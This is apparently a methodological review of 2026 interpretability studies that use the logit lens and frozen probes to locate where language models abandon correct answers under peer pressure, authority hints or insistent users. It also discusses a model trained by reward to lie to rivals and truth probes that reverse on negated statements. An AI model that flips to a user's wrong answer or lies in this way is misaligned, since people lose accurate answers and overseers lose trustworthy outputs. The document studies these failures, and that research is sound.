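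The pressured prompt repeats the target letter several times, which may cause a brief early lead. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, control for such repetition when they measure final outputs by using the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which mentions a letter without endorsing it. Running the lens on a similar prompt would show whether Gemma's layer 10 reflects persuasion or only repetition.

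### Averages hide different kinds of question

Kumarappan and Mujoo list one onset per condition, which suggests that they apply their rule to a curve averaged over the questions. Such an average can hide whether the answer flips early, late or not at all on individual questions.

Take 100 invented questions and suppose that from layer 15 on, whichever answer leads does so by 0.8. On 30 questions the target leads from layer 15. On another 30 the correct answer leads until layer 26 and the target from layer 27. On the remaining 40 the correct answer always leads. The average gap is

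layers 15 to 26: 0.8 × (30 − 70) / 100 = −0.32

from layer 27: 0.8 × (60 − 40) / 100 = +0.16

Every rule now gives layer 27, although half the flips were complete at layer 15 and 40 questions never flipped. If all 60 flips had happened early, the onset would be layer 15. Averaging also makes the change look gradual when individual questions switch abruptly at different layers.

The same problem appears in real data. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's main table, six of the 12 conditions have a dash instead of an onset, including the direct user assertion, in which a user insists on the wrong answer. Yet by the paper's hidden-state measure at layer 25, 44% of the questions in that condition had switched to the target answer. The appendix gives the onset for this condition as layer 27.

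In a second table, which covers 16 conditions, a dash in the onset column means that the rule was not met by layer 17. The main table seems to follow the same convention. At least 70.25% of questions switched in each of the nine conditions with an onset, compared with 46% or less in each of the seven without one. Averaging would produce roughly this pattern, because the mean gap tends to stay negative until the target leads on about half the questions.

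For the same direct assertion, the onset is at layer 16 on calculation-heavy science and mathematics questions, 11 layers earlier than on the humanities questions. More of the questions also switched (65.5%). Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute the shift to one mechanism that calculation questions trigger more easily. As the invented example shows, a larger share of early flips could move the average onset this far even if no individual question switched sooner.

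Joswin and colleagues reduce this mixture by plotting only questions that flipped. This ensures that the target leads at the final layer, but the flips can still occur at different layers. Their plots for the less authoritative speakers use the questions that the physician flipped, and for Gemma the average curves for those speakers never cross. They conclude that authority changes how strong the override is, not where it occurs. But even the first-year medical student flipped 68 questions, and an average dominated by questions that did not flip cannot show where those 68 crossed.

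Questions also differ in how firmly the model held the right answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues measure this as the log-odds of the correct answer over the suggested one on the clean prompt. They call the amount by which a suggestion reduces that lead its *push*:

push = log-odds on the clean prompt − log-odds on the pressured prompt

A flip requires a push at least as large as the original lead. Kumarappan and Mujoo's filter, which keeps questions with a clean probability above 0.8, still leaves a wide range of leads. If D has 0.81 and A has 0.10, the lead is about 2.1, whereas with 0.998 and 0.001 it is about 6.9. A push of 3 would flip only the first answer. Yao and colleagues therefore compare suggestions within five groups of questions with similar leads, and researchers could measure onset layers within such groups too. But when an objection in a later turn named an alternative,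 most of the post-trained models they tested gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by finding the onset layer for each question separately, then reporting the spread and the share of questions with no onset. *Hidden Commitment* (2026), which studies how models settle on one of two candidate answers, does part of this by reporting the median onset over 30 items. The median was layer 4.5 for the logit-lens margin between the two answers' first tokens, layer 11 for an internal signal that its researchers had localised, and layer 15 for a signal from attention alone. The choice of signal moved the onset by more layers in that experiment than the choice of rule did in the worked curve.

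### A coarse grid and a finer rerun

Which layers researchers sample can also change an onset. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on two grids of layers to see whether a probe starts to work earlier in the network for factual questions than for reasoning problems. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems. Each pairing of a model with a question set is a *cell*.

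Their probe reads the last position of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. They score it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random question from one class above a random question from the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The onset is the first depth at which AUROC reaches 0.65.

The pre-registered test used five depths: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the way through the network. Across 22 cells, reasoning onsets came an average of 13.64 percentage points of depth later (95% interval 2.27 to 27.27). This met the pre-registered criterion, but the researchers judged the result fragile in their own audit. Every onset fell at 25, 50 or 75%, an exact permutation test gave p = 0.052, and dropping two cells more than halved the difference, to 6.06 points.

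They then repeated the probing at 21 depths, 5 percentage points apart, and required AUROC to reach 0.65 at two consecutive depths. The mean onset was 6.8% for factual questions and 28.1% for reasoning, so the difference grew to 21.26 points (interval 9.72 to 33.05, p = 0.004, 24 cells). Nine of the 11 factual cells now had their onset at 5% depth, whereas the coarse grid could not record an onset before 25%.

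The result from the finer grid is stronger but not decisive. Ghosh and colleagues fixed the new grid and rule before the rerun but after seeing the first results, so the rerun was not pre-registered. The difference also depends heavily on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Without it, the difference falls to 12.63 points, and the lower end of the interval is 1.31. Five of the cells with harder mathematics problems had onsets at 5%, as did most of the factual cells.

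In nine of the 11 factual cells, the probe at its onset layer did no better than a classifier trained only on weighted word counts from the question. An onset at 5% depth may therefore show only that the hidden state carries information about the question's wording, and a finer grid cannot rule this out.

These onsets also don't show the layer at which a correct answer appears. For each question, Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. The probe predicts whether that disagreement is above or below the median for the cell. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as consistent, so the probe can succeed at a layer where nothing yet distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

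## Frozen probes tested on pressured prompts

Unlike the logit lens, a linear probe learns separate directions for each layer, so it can also detect answers that the output matrix can't decode. But how to interpret a probe's failure depends on the hidden states used to train it. Several studies from 2026 train the probe only on clean prompts and then apply it unchanged to pressured ones.

### Fitting and freezing the probe

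For multiple-choice questions like the Kant example, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on every clean prompt and save the hidden state at the last position, just before the answer letter, for each layer.
2. For each layer, fit a four-way linear probe that predicts the correct letter from these states.
3. Check the probe on clean prompts left out of the fitting.
4. Freeze the probe, so that its weights no longer change.
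5. Run the model on the pressured prompts, apply the frozen probe to the new hidden states, and count how often it outputs the correct letter.

Step 3 is essential, because if the probe already fails on held-out clean prompts, its failure on pressured prompts reveals nothing about pressure.

Freezing ensures that any change in the probe's output comes from the hidden state. The probe's preference for D over A is

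s_D − s_A = (w_D − w_A) · x + (b_D − b_A)

If pressure changes the hidden state from x to x + δ, the probe's preference for D over A changes by exactly (w_D − w_A) · δ. The probe therefore registers only the part of δ that lies along its directions. It tests whether the pattern that indicated D on clean prompts still indicates D under pressure, and it can miss D if the pressured state encodes it in another form.

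A retrained probe could find that other form, but comparisons between conditions would then be harder to interpret. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, measured this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and reverse it for a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true bit on ally trials and scored them on rival trials, using 14 wordings of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when each wording had its own probe, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 when all 14 shared one frozen probe.

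In the same experiment, the new probe and the frozen probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly for one wording, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Probes that are equally good on clean data can therefore disagree almost completely elsewhere, so even a frozen probe's below-chance score may depend on which probe the training happened to find. Researchers could check this by fitting several probes on different subsets of the clean prompts and reporting the spread of their scores.

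A frozen probe can also fail because the task has changed. In another of Jayabahu's tests, the model had to work out the bit from two quantities instead of reading it in the prompt. A probe frozen on the original task scored 0.282, although the model lied on only 23.5% of the rival trials. Probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000.

### Peer pressure on Llama-3.1-8B

Kumarappan and Mujoo trained 33 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each hidden state from layer 0 to 32. They used the same 400 questions and target answers as for the logit lens, and most of the pressured prompts again contained peer responses. The conditions differed in how strong the arguments were, whether the prompt claimed the models all agreed, and where the responses appeared in the conversation.

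The table shows six of the 16 conditions. *Yield* is the researchers' measure of how many questions switched to the target answer at layer 25.

| Source of the pressure | Final-layer probe accuracy | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed viewpoints, weak arguments, no claim of agreement | 88.5% | 10.25% |
| One insistent user | 35.5% | 44.0% |
| Peer responses in the model's own earlier turns, strong arguments, no claim of agreement | 27.0% | 70.25% |
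| Named peers in the user's message, strong arguments, claim of agreement (standard condition) | 18.75% | 75.75% |
| Peer responses in the model's own earlier turns, strong arguments, claim of agreement | 1.5% | 97.75% |
| Peer responses as the output of a tool, weak arguments, claim of agreement | 0.5% | 99.75% |

When accuracy falls towards chance (25%), Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret this as the answer signal degrading. They call accuracy below 25% *substitution* and define it as "a directional flip in the readout". On the pressured Kant question, the final-layer probe gives A a probability of 81%.

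The lowest scores are strong evidence of more than noise. A probe that always output the same letter would score about 25%, but a probe with 0.5% accuracy was right on only two of 400 questions, so its errors must depend on the question.

The 25% threshold is less useful for sorting the other conditions. If the probe reads the target on a share f of the questions and the correct answer on the rest, its accuracy is 1 − f, which falls below 25% only when f exceeds 75%. In the condition with 27.0% accuracy, the probe did about as well as guessing, yet 70% of the hidden states were closer to the target than to the correct answer. This condition does not show substitution by the paper's definition, although the model's internal answer may have switched to the target on most questions.

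In 12 of the 16 conditions, accuracy and yield add up to between 96% and 102%, as they would if nearly every question had either switched or stayed. Lower accuracy may therefore mean mainly that more questions switched, rather than that the answer changed more deeply on each one. The insistent-user condition is an exception, with a total of 79.5%. Part of that gap may arise because yield is measured at layer 25, before the average logit-lens curve for this condition crosses at layer 27.

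Pressured prompts are longer than clean ones and look different, which could by itself lower a probe's accuracy. This is unlikely to explain the low accuracy in the standard condition, because probe accuracy rose from 18.75% to 66.5% when Kumarappan and Mujoo kept the peer responses identical but instructed the model to be sceptical of claims about other models' answers.

There is less evidence that the probes work on clean prompts. The paper gives held-out clean accuracy only for a second set of probes, trained without the answer suffix, which scored 78.8% at the last layer. The main probes' 88.5% accuracy under the weakest pressure suggests that they work too, but those prompts contain the same questions as the clean ones, so the score would be too high if the probes had partly memorised which letter belongs to which question. Memorisation can't explain the 1.5% accuracy, though, because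 it would also raise accuracy under pressure.

Results from the second set of probes also suggest that chance accuracy is not exactly 25%. These probes scored about 30.5% at layers 0 to 4. At layer 0, the last position holds the same token in every prompt, so a probe there can only output one letter, and 30.5% is presumably that letter's share of the correct answers. An imbalance of that size makes an accuracy of 18.75% somewhat less remarkable, but it matters little for an accuracy of 1.5%.

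### How yield is measured

To compute yield, Kumarappan and Mujoo first apply linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to the clean states at layer 25. This method reduces each state from 4,096 numbers to three, chosen to separate the four answer letters as well as possible. The average position of the clean states for a letter is its *centroid*. A question counts towards the yield if its pressured state, reduced in the same way, satisfies

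distance(state, target centroid) < distance(state, correct centroid)

Yield is thus a second frozen readout fitted on clean prompts. It doesn't depend much on which wrong options the researchers chose as targets. In the standard condition, it was 75.75% in the original experiment, and 78.0% and 79.5% with two other random selections of targets.

Yield compares only two centroids, so hidden states that carried no information about the answer would give about 50%, not the 25% that two of the paper's yield plots mark as chance. Kumarappan and Mujoo in effect produced this case by accident when they applied the LDA to a token position it was not fitted for. Yields in all 16 conditions were then between 43.5% and 48.5%. The 44% yield for the insistent user could therefore mean that 44% of the questions switched, or that many states lost the answer signal without gaining another. The yields of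 76% and 98% are too high for the second explanation.

The measure is also sensitive to the clean questions used to fit it. In the version without the answer suffix, Kumarappan and Mujoo increased the number of clean questions from 400 to 2,000, and the yield when four peers all argued for the *correct* answer rose from 8.25% to 38.5%. Nobody in those prompts asserted a wrong answer, so these are false positives. Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute them to the added questions, which moved the centroids away from the kind of question being tested. In the main version with the suffix, the corresponding yield was 0% when the peer responses appeared in the model's own earlier turns.

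### Medical hints from people of rising expertise

Joswin and colleagues applied frozen probes to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset. Each pressured prompt added a one-line hint attributing a wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year medical student, a chief medical resident or a board-certified physician. All four favoured the same wrong option, so only their stated expertise varied. Accuracy fell further with each step up in expertise.

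The researchers trained a linear probe and a non-linear probe (a small neural network) on the clean states at each layer, and scored both on held-out questions.

In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of both probes dropped from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28 on questions where the physician's hint flipped the model's answer. On questions where the model resisted the hint, the clean-trained probes transferred almost perfectly, regardless of who gave the hint. The hints had the same format in both groups, so format alone cannot explain the drop. The other two models showed the same contrast.

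The 5% in Gemma is not directly comparable with the 18.75% in Llama, because Joswin and colleagues scored only the questions on which the model flipped its answer, while Kumarappan and Mujoo scored all 400.

Sorting questions by the model's output also makes it easier to get a sharp contrast in probe accuracy between flipped and resisted questions. In the last layers, the hidden state must encode the letter the model is about to output. A probe that tracks this letter will fail on flipped questions and succeed on resisted ones, whatever else the state contains. On clean prompts that the model answers correctly, the output letter is also the correct letter, so a probe trained on them could have learned to track either one.

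If accuracy on Gemma's pressured states was above 90% before layer 28, as the description implies, the correct answer was readable in those runs and then disappeared from the readout. Gemma would then have literally abandoned the answer, unlike Llama in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where the correct answer never took a clear lead under pressure. The order of question and opinion could explain the difference, or the different models and readouts could.

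Hints from less senior people lowered the probes' accuracy less, even on the questions where they flipped the model's answer. The resident's hints flipped 291 questions, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68. Since the model gave the hinted letter on all of these, the smaller drop means that the probe sometimes still found the correct letter. The hinted letter may have won by only a small margin on these questions. However, the curves for the students are noisy, and their small sets of flipped questions differ from the physician's.

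### Substitution and erasure are different claims

Kumarappan and Mujoo define substitution as a change in a probe's readout from the correct answer to another answer. The correct answer could still be elsewhere in the hidden state. Erasure means that no probe could recover the correct answer from any part of that state.

Joswin and colleagues claim both substitution and erasure. They write that the hidden state now encodes the hinted answer in the subspace the probe had learned to read. They also argue that if the model had only moved the correct answer elsewhere, the non-linear probe would have detected it. Because both probes failed, they conclude that the model's representation of the answer was "actively erased rather than merely reorganized into a different subspace".

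That conclusion does not follow from the experiment. The neural network can learn more complicated patterns than the linear probe, but it was trained on the same clean states. If pressure moves the answer into a format that does not occur on clean prompts, neither probe was trained to read it. Retraining a probe on pressured states would test this more directly.

Kumarappan and Mujoo distinguish substitution from the mechanism that causes it. Through interventions, they identify that mechanism as suppression of the features that support the correct answer. In their appendix, they blur this distinction by describing the below-chance scores as a sign of "directional substitution rather than suppression". A low score from a frozen probe can't distinguish the two, because weakening the correct answer and strengthening the target can both put the target ahead.

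Ni and Zou summarise earlier studies of answer tokens as finding the correct answer "overridden or erased in late layers". They had first tried to read the answer letter too, and tested the method by instructing a model to report a given letter regardless of its own answer. At the layer they had chosen in advance, their readout ranked the letter of the model's own answer first in none of 1,000 cases, so they looked for an unstated fact behind the answer instead.

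### Related designs from 2026

The most extreme reversal comes from a frozen-probe test of deception. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals in the secret-bit game, until it gave a false answer on every rival trial tested. A probe fitted only on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer. Such extreme values are easier to reach with two possible answers than with four, because with two, a wrong answer is always the opposite of the right one. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit perfectly from the same hidden states, so Jayabahu does not take the result as evidence that the bit had been erased.

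When the type of pressure changes, a frozen probe's accuracy can fall to chance without its predictions reversing. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a linear probe to detect sycophantic responses, those that go along with the user, on examples in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The results are averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe transferred to new questions, close paraphrases and another dataset. When the user instead challenged the model's answer in a later turn, accuracy fell to 50–51%, about chance for two classes. AUROC was still 0.79–0.82, so the probe ranked the responses fairly well, but its original cut-off no longer separated them. Reporting a ranking measure alongside accuracy would show when a probe at chance accuracy still carries a usable signal.

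In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for clean and pressured runs, using MMLU science questions on which the user's opinion had flipped the model's answer. The probes read the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention. In the heads that retrieve the answer, they decoded the correct letter in the clean run and the user's letter in the pressured run. Because each condition had its own probes, this change can't be an artefact of applying a clean-trained probe to unfamiliar states. The result covers only those heads, so the correct answer could remain elsewhere in the residual stream.

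## What accuracy below chance does and does not prove

The frozen probe's accuracy fell below 25% in seven of the 16 conditions that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested. The argument for calling this substitution is that noise alone would keep accuracy near chance. A much lower score requires errors that depend on the correct answer, so something must be pulling the probe towards wrong options.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrow. Accuracy below chance does not show which wrong letter the probe gives, on how many questions its output has changed, or why it changed.

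### Different mixtures behind one score

Pressure need not affect every question in the same way. Suppose the probe switches to the target answer on a share f of the questions, gives a random letter on a share n, and still gives the correct letter on the rest. The switched questions add nothing to its accuracy, and the random ones add a quarter of their share:

accuracy = (1 − f − n) + n/4

This is below 25% only when

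f > 0.75 × (1 − n)

This is the 75% threshold already described if there is no noise, but far fewer switches are enough once noise is added. The table shows five invented cases with 400 questions each.

| What happens to the 400 questions | Correct letter | Target | Each other wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 300 switch to the target, 100 intact | 25% | 75% | 0% |
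| 240 switch to the target, 160 intact | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 80 switch to the target, 320 random | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| All move to a randomly chosen wrong letter | 0% | 33% | 33% |

The first two cases have the same accuracy, although one is pure noise and the other is substitution on three quarters of the questions. The third has three times as many switches as the fourth, but only the fourth is below the floor. In the last case, accuracy is zero, yet the probe doesn't favour the target.

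If this mixture is the right description, then for an accuracy a below 25%, the share of switched questions is between 1 − 4a (no question intact) and 1 − a (no question random). An accuracy of 1.5% gives a share between 94% and 98.5%, so the probe must have switched on almost every question. The 18.75% in the standard condition gives a share between 25% and 81%. An accuracy just below chance is therefore compatible with a wide range of substitution rates.

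Yield, the second frozen readout in this experiment, can narrow the range. States without any answer signal count towards it about half the time, so

yield = f + n/2

Adding the two equations gives accuracy + yield = 1 − n/4, so n = 4 × (1 − accuracy − yield). In the standard condition, accuracy was 18.75% and yield was 75.75%, which works out to 22% random, 65% switched and 13% intact. In another condition, the peer responses arrived as the output of a tool, with weak arguments and no claim of agreement. Yield was almost the same, at 75.25%, but accuracy was 26.75%. These sum to slightly more than 100%, which leaves no room for random answers and implies that about three quarters of the questions switched. So switching may well have been more common in the condition with above-chance accuracy than in the one with below-chance accuracy.

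These estimates are rough, because an error of one point in the sum changes n by four points and the two readouts come from different layers. The difference in layers can matter a lot. In the condition with one insistent user, the accuracy of 35.5% and yield of 44% imply that 82% of questions were random and only 3% switched, which would be almost pure degradation. But yield was measured at layer 25, and many questions could have switched after that. If none were random, up to 64.5% could have switched by the last layer. The wrong answers could help distinguish the two explanations, since noise would spread them over all three wrong letters and late switching would concentrate them on the target.

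### An asserted answer that is always wrong

Below-chance accuracy also depends on how the researchers choose the target. Kumarappan and Mujoo choose it only from the three wrong options, and the main test by Joswin and colleagues uses only wrong hints. A probe that only read off the asserted letter would therefore score 0%. If the asserted letter were drawn at random from all four options, the same probe would score 25%, because a quarter of the assertions would be true.

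A less extreme probe shows the same effect. If it gives the asserted letter on 80% of questions and is right on 90% of the others, its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% with wrong assertions and 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.18 = 38% with random assertions. Only the first score is below the 25% chance level and would count as substitution, although the probe responds to assertions in the same way in both cases.

A score below 25% is good evidence that the readout follows the assertion, but it is weak evidence about what happened to the correct answer. Because the asserted answer is always wrong, a retrained probe could also inflate its score to 33% just by learning to avoid the asserted letter.

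The readouts seem to depend on whether the model accepts the assertion, not just on which letter the prompt repeats. In one of Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, the user's message included answers from four peers. Yield was 80.25% when all four asserted the target, but only 12.75% when three asserted it and one argued for the correct answer. The probe's recovery under the sceptical instruction also supports this interpretation.

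Random assertions would still make the results easier to interpret. Researchers could report how often the probe's output matches the assertion and how often it matches the correct answer, and a rise in one rate would no longer force a fall in the other.

### Scoring only the questions that flipped

Joswin and colleagues conclude from the 5% probe accuracy in Gemma-2-9B that the correct answer is "not merely absent but actively displaced". But the 5% covers only flipped questions, on which the model always outputs the target, a wrong answer. If the probe agrees with the model's output on a share m of these questions, its accuracy can be at most 1 − m. In the last layers, m should be high because the hidden state there encodes the output the model is about to give. If m were 95%, accuracy could not exceed 5%.

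The selection makes a large difference to the number. Under the physician's hint, Gemma still answered 34% of the questions correctly. Suppose that all its errors were flips, and that the probe scored 5% on these and 98% on the questions where the model resisted. Accuracy over all the questions would be

0.66 × 5% + 0.34 × 98% ≈ 37%

which is well above the chance floor. For Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 15% correctly, the same assumptions give about 19%. The 5% and the 37% would describe the same hidden states.

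However, selecting on the output does not determine what the earlier layers contain. A model that outputs the target could have favoured the correct answer at layer 20, or no answer at all. The Gemma curve's height before the fall and the layer at which it falls are therefore informative, but how low it goes afterwards adds little.

Questions that the model gets wrong without any hint would make a useful comparison. There should be plenty of them, because the three models answered only about 60% of the medical questions correctly on clean prompts. If frozen probes also scored close to zero on those errors in the last layers, a near-zero score would be a sign of wrong answers in general, not of pressure specifically.

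### How firm the 25% floor is

The 25% chance level assumes that each of the four letters is the correct answer equally often. If one letter was correct on 30.5% of the questions, as the early-layer scores of Kumarappan and Mujoo's second set of probes suggest, the other three would be correct on 23.2% on average, and one of them could be correct even less often. A probe that always chose a letter that is correct for 75 of the 400 questions would score 18.75%, even if nothing steered it away from the right answers.

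Pressured prompts could make a probe choose the same letter for every question, because their length and format may shift all the hidden states in the same direction. In *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, King and Dehaene (2014) warn that a classifier applied to new brain recordings may put every trial in one category. For two classes, they recommend using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). With four letters, researchers can calculate accuracy separately for the questions whose answer is A, B, C and D, then average the four results. A probe that always chooses the same letter scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other three, for an average of exactly 25%.

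Sampling error is easier to handle. For a useless probe on 400 balanced questions, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The probe's accuracy of 18.75% in the standard condition is 2.9 standard errors below the 25% expected by chance, which is hard to attribute to luck. In the condition with peer responses as tool output, strong arguments and no claim of agreement, it scored 20.75%, or 83 correct answers. This is borderline, since a two-sided test at the 5% level requires 82 or fewer. If 16 probes all performed at chance, about one would fall outside the test's limits by luck. The 81% yield in the second condition is much better evidence of substitution than the probe's accuracy relative to chance.

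Small samples allow much larger deviations from chance. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, cites a finding that classifiers can reach 70% accuracy on small two-class datasets whose labels carry no information. Scores below chance can be just as misleading. With fewer than 13 four-option questions, even a score of zero is not significantly below chance at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

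Cross-validation, in which researchers train a classifier on part of the data and score it on the rest, can itself produce accuracy below chance. For example, a dataset might have 100 questions for each answer letter, and a useless probe might always output the most common letter in its training data. If researchers hold out one question whose answer is D, the training data has 99 Ds and 100 of every other letter, so the probe gets that question wrong. The same happens with every other question, so accuracy is 0%.

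Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, found that the cross-validated accuracy of linear classifiers can fall considerably below chance when samples are small and effects are weak. Jo Etzel (2016) illustrates the cause in a blog post about the paper, using two classes of 12 points each whose averages barely differ. If the points held out for testing are above their class average, the remaining training points average below it, and vice versa. In one split, the class with the higher average in the training data had the lower average in the test data, and the classifier got only one of eight test points right.

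Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend randomisation tests, which compare the score with those obtained after shuffling the labels. These tests also avoid the simple error formula's assumption that accuracies follow a binomial distribution. Cross-validated accuracies do not follow one, according to *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health.

This bias is unlikely to explain the results under pressure. Joswin and colleagues used cross-validation, but their probes had a strong signal in Gemma, and the same procedure gave near-perfect accuracy on the resisted questions. In early layers, where even clean accuracy is close to chance, the bias could easily cause a small dip below 25%.

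Etzel treats accuracy well below chance as a sign that something has gone wrong. A reader of Etzel's post had tried to decode which of two sounds an animal or person had heard. Accuracy was around 30% with the real labels and 50% with shuffled ones, and Etzel suspected a labelling or processing error. A similar bug could ruin a test of a frozen probe. If every answer label were shifted by one letter, a perfect probe would score zero, and shuffling the labels would not expose the mistake. Testing the probe in a condition where it should succeed would expose it. Kumarappan and Mujoo have such a condition, their weakest pressure, under which the probe scored 88.5%.

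### Forced-choice tests for feigned impairment

Psychologists use below-chance scores to detect people who feign a memory or sensory loss. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains the usual test, which offers two answers to every question. Someone with a genuine loss has to guess and scores about 50%, while someone feigning one often picks wrong answers on purpose and can score much lower. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) describes scores below chance as the best determinant of malingering.

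In psychology, a score far below chance is evidence that a person's knowledge is intact, because people can avoid the right answers consistently only if they recognise them. Joswin and colleagues draw the opposite inference about language models, taking such a score as part of their evidence that the knowledge is gone.

A forced-choice test does not tell examinees which answer is wrong, so they have to know this themselves to score consistently below chance. A pressured prompt names a wrong answer, which the model can follow whether or not any trace of the correct answer remains, and the probe's accuracy can fall to zero in either case. A low score on such prompts therefore does not show whether the model has kept or lost the answer.

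Low scores can also have more mundane causes. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (2020), a paper on hearing tests, uses the binomial distribution to set a lower limit on the scores that guessing can plausibly produce. It treats a score below the limit as a possible sign of malingering or of a systematic technical or procedural error.

Researchers in the same field warn against treating chance accuracy as proof that knowledge is absent. According to Orthey and colleagues, testing for below-chance scores in laboratory studies detects only 40 to 60% of people who feign, while correctly classifying about 95% of genuine performers. Many of the people it misses deliberately mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

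To find a better test for this group, Orthey and colleagues asked students to feign red–green colour blindness and analysed 73 who had mixed their answers. In the standard version of the test, the number of correct answers did not distinguish these students from simulated guessers (AUC 0.53), but the number of times they alternated between right and wrong answers distinguished them moderately well (AUC 0.69). In a second version, the researchers varied the opacity of the coloured squares, which does not affect a guesser's accuracy. Accuracy was significantly related to opacity for 27.8% of the students in that version, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers.

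Likewise, when a frozen probe scores close to 25%, its individual outputs can distinguish guessing from frequent switching, although the total cannot.

How often below-chance scores occur also depends on the test. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessment and found that two produced significantly below-chance results more often than the third. For the same reason, the number of conditions in which a frozen probe's accuracy falls below 25% is a poor measure of how common substitution is, unless the probes and prompts are comparable.

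### Reversed signals in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have a closer equivalent of the frozen probe. They train a classifier on brain activity at one moment and apply it unchanged to another moment or experimental condition. In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* (2014), people heard four identical sounds followed by a fifth that was either the same or different, and classifiers were trained to distinguish the two cases. One classifier, trained on activity 114 milliseconds after the fifth sound, had an AUC of 70.7% at that moment but only 34.3% at 200 milliseconds. Chance is 50%, so the classifier was systematically assigning the later activity to the opposite class.

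King and Dehaene interpret accuracy below chance as a sign that a pattern of brain activity has returned with its polarity reversed, not that the brain has lost the information. They list the cause of such reversals as an open question. In a two-class task, a classifier with an AUC of 0% would be as informative as one with 100%, since swapping its two labels would make every answer right.

The sound experiment also tested whether the reversal was complete. If the pattern had simply changed sign, an AUC of 70.7% should have become 29.3%, but the reversed signal was significantly weaker than the original. Classifiers trained separately at each moment in between also stayed above chance, whereas a simple change of sign would have passed through a point with no signal. The researchers concluded that the reversal was only partial and that the brain produced a different pattern at the later moment.

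A similar test would work for language models. If pressure puts the target exactly where the correct answer used to be, a frozen probe should give the target under pressure as often as it gives the correct letter on held-out clean prompts. If it gives the target less often, pressure does more than swap one letter for the other.

### Counting which wrong answer the probe gives

A better statistic than accuracy is the share of probe outputs equal to the target, compared with the share for each of the other wrong options. Let C be the share of correct outputs, T the share of target outputs and O the average share of the two remaining letters. In the mixture described earlier, random outputs are spread evenly over the four letters, so

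f = T − O

n = 4 × O

In the third and fourth cases of the table, T − O gives 60% and 20%, which are the true shares of switched questions. The calculation works equally well above and below chance and doesn't require a second readout at another layer.

The comparison also has a simple baseline if the researchers draw the target at random from the three wrong options, as Kumarappan and Mujoo did when they repeated the experiment with new targets. A probe whose output is unaffected by the target will pick it in one third of its errors on average, even if the probe always picks the same letter or the correct answers are unbalanced. In the standard condition the frozen probe made 325 errors, so about 108 of them should fall on the target by chance, with a standard error of 8.5. Accuracy would be 18.75% whether 110 or 250 of the errors fell on the target, but 250 would be overwhelming evidence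 of a pull towards it and 110 would be evidence of none.

An earlier version of this idea appears in Halawi and colleagues' experiment on false examples. Their *permuted score* is the share of cases in which the model chooses the label that the false examples would assign to the new case. To compare tasks with different numbers of labels, they divided this share by a random classifier's score, one over the number of labels, so a result of 1 means chance. They calculated the score for the model's outputs on nine datasets with more than two labels, but it can be calculated for a probe in the same way.

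When the probe is mostly right, comparing the target with the other wrong options works better than using this fixed baseline. If the probe gives the correct letter on 88% of questions, the target on 8% and each of the other two letters on 2%, it gives the target four times as often as either alternative. Yet the permuted score is 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32, which looks like avoidance of the target.

Comparing T with O can also help distinguish weaker support for the correct answer from a shift toward the asserted one, since both can lower accuracy. If pressure only weakened the correct answer, the probe would tend to choose whichever wrong option already had the most support in the hidden state. A randomly chosen target would be that option on about a third of the questions, so T would be close to O even if accuracy fell to zero. If T is much larger than O, the asserted answer must have influenced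 the readout.

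## Probes that reverse under lying instructions, role play and negation

The prompts in the pressure studies name a wrong answer, so a probe could score below chance by picking out that answer. But probes have also scored far below chance when the prompt named no wrong answer. Most of these experiments use *truth probes*, which classify the hidden state for a statement or answer as true or false, so chance is 50% rather than 25%.

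### Negated statements

Negating a statement can be enough to reverse a probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained truth probes on hidden states from three late layers of LLaMA 30B. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, but only 37–41% accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72–77% to 43–56%. Five of the six scores on negated statements were below chance.

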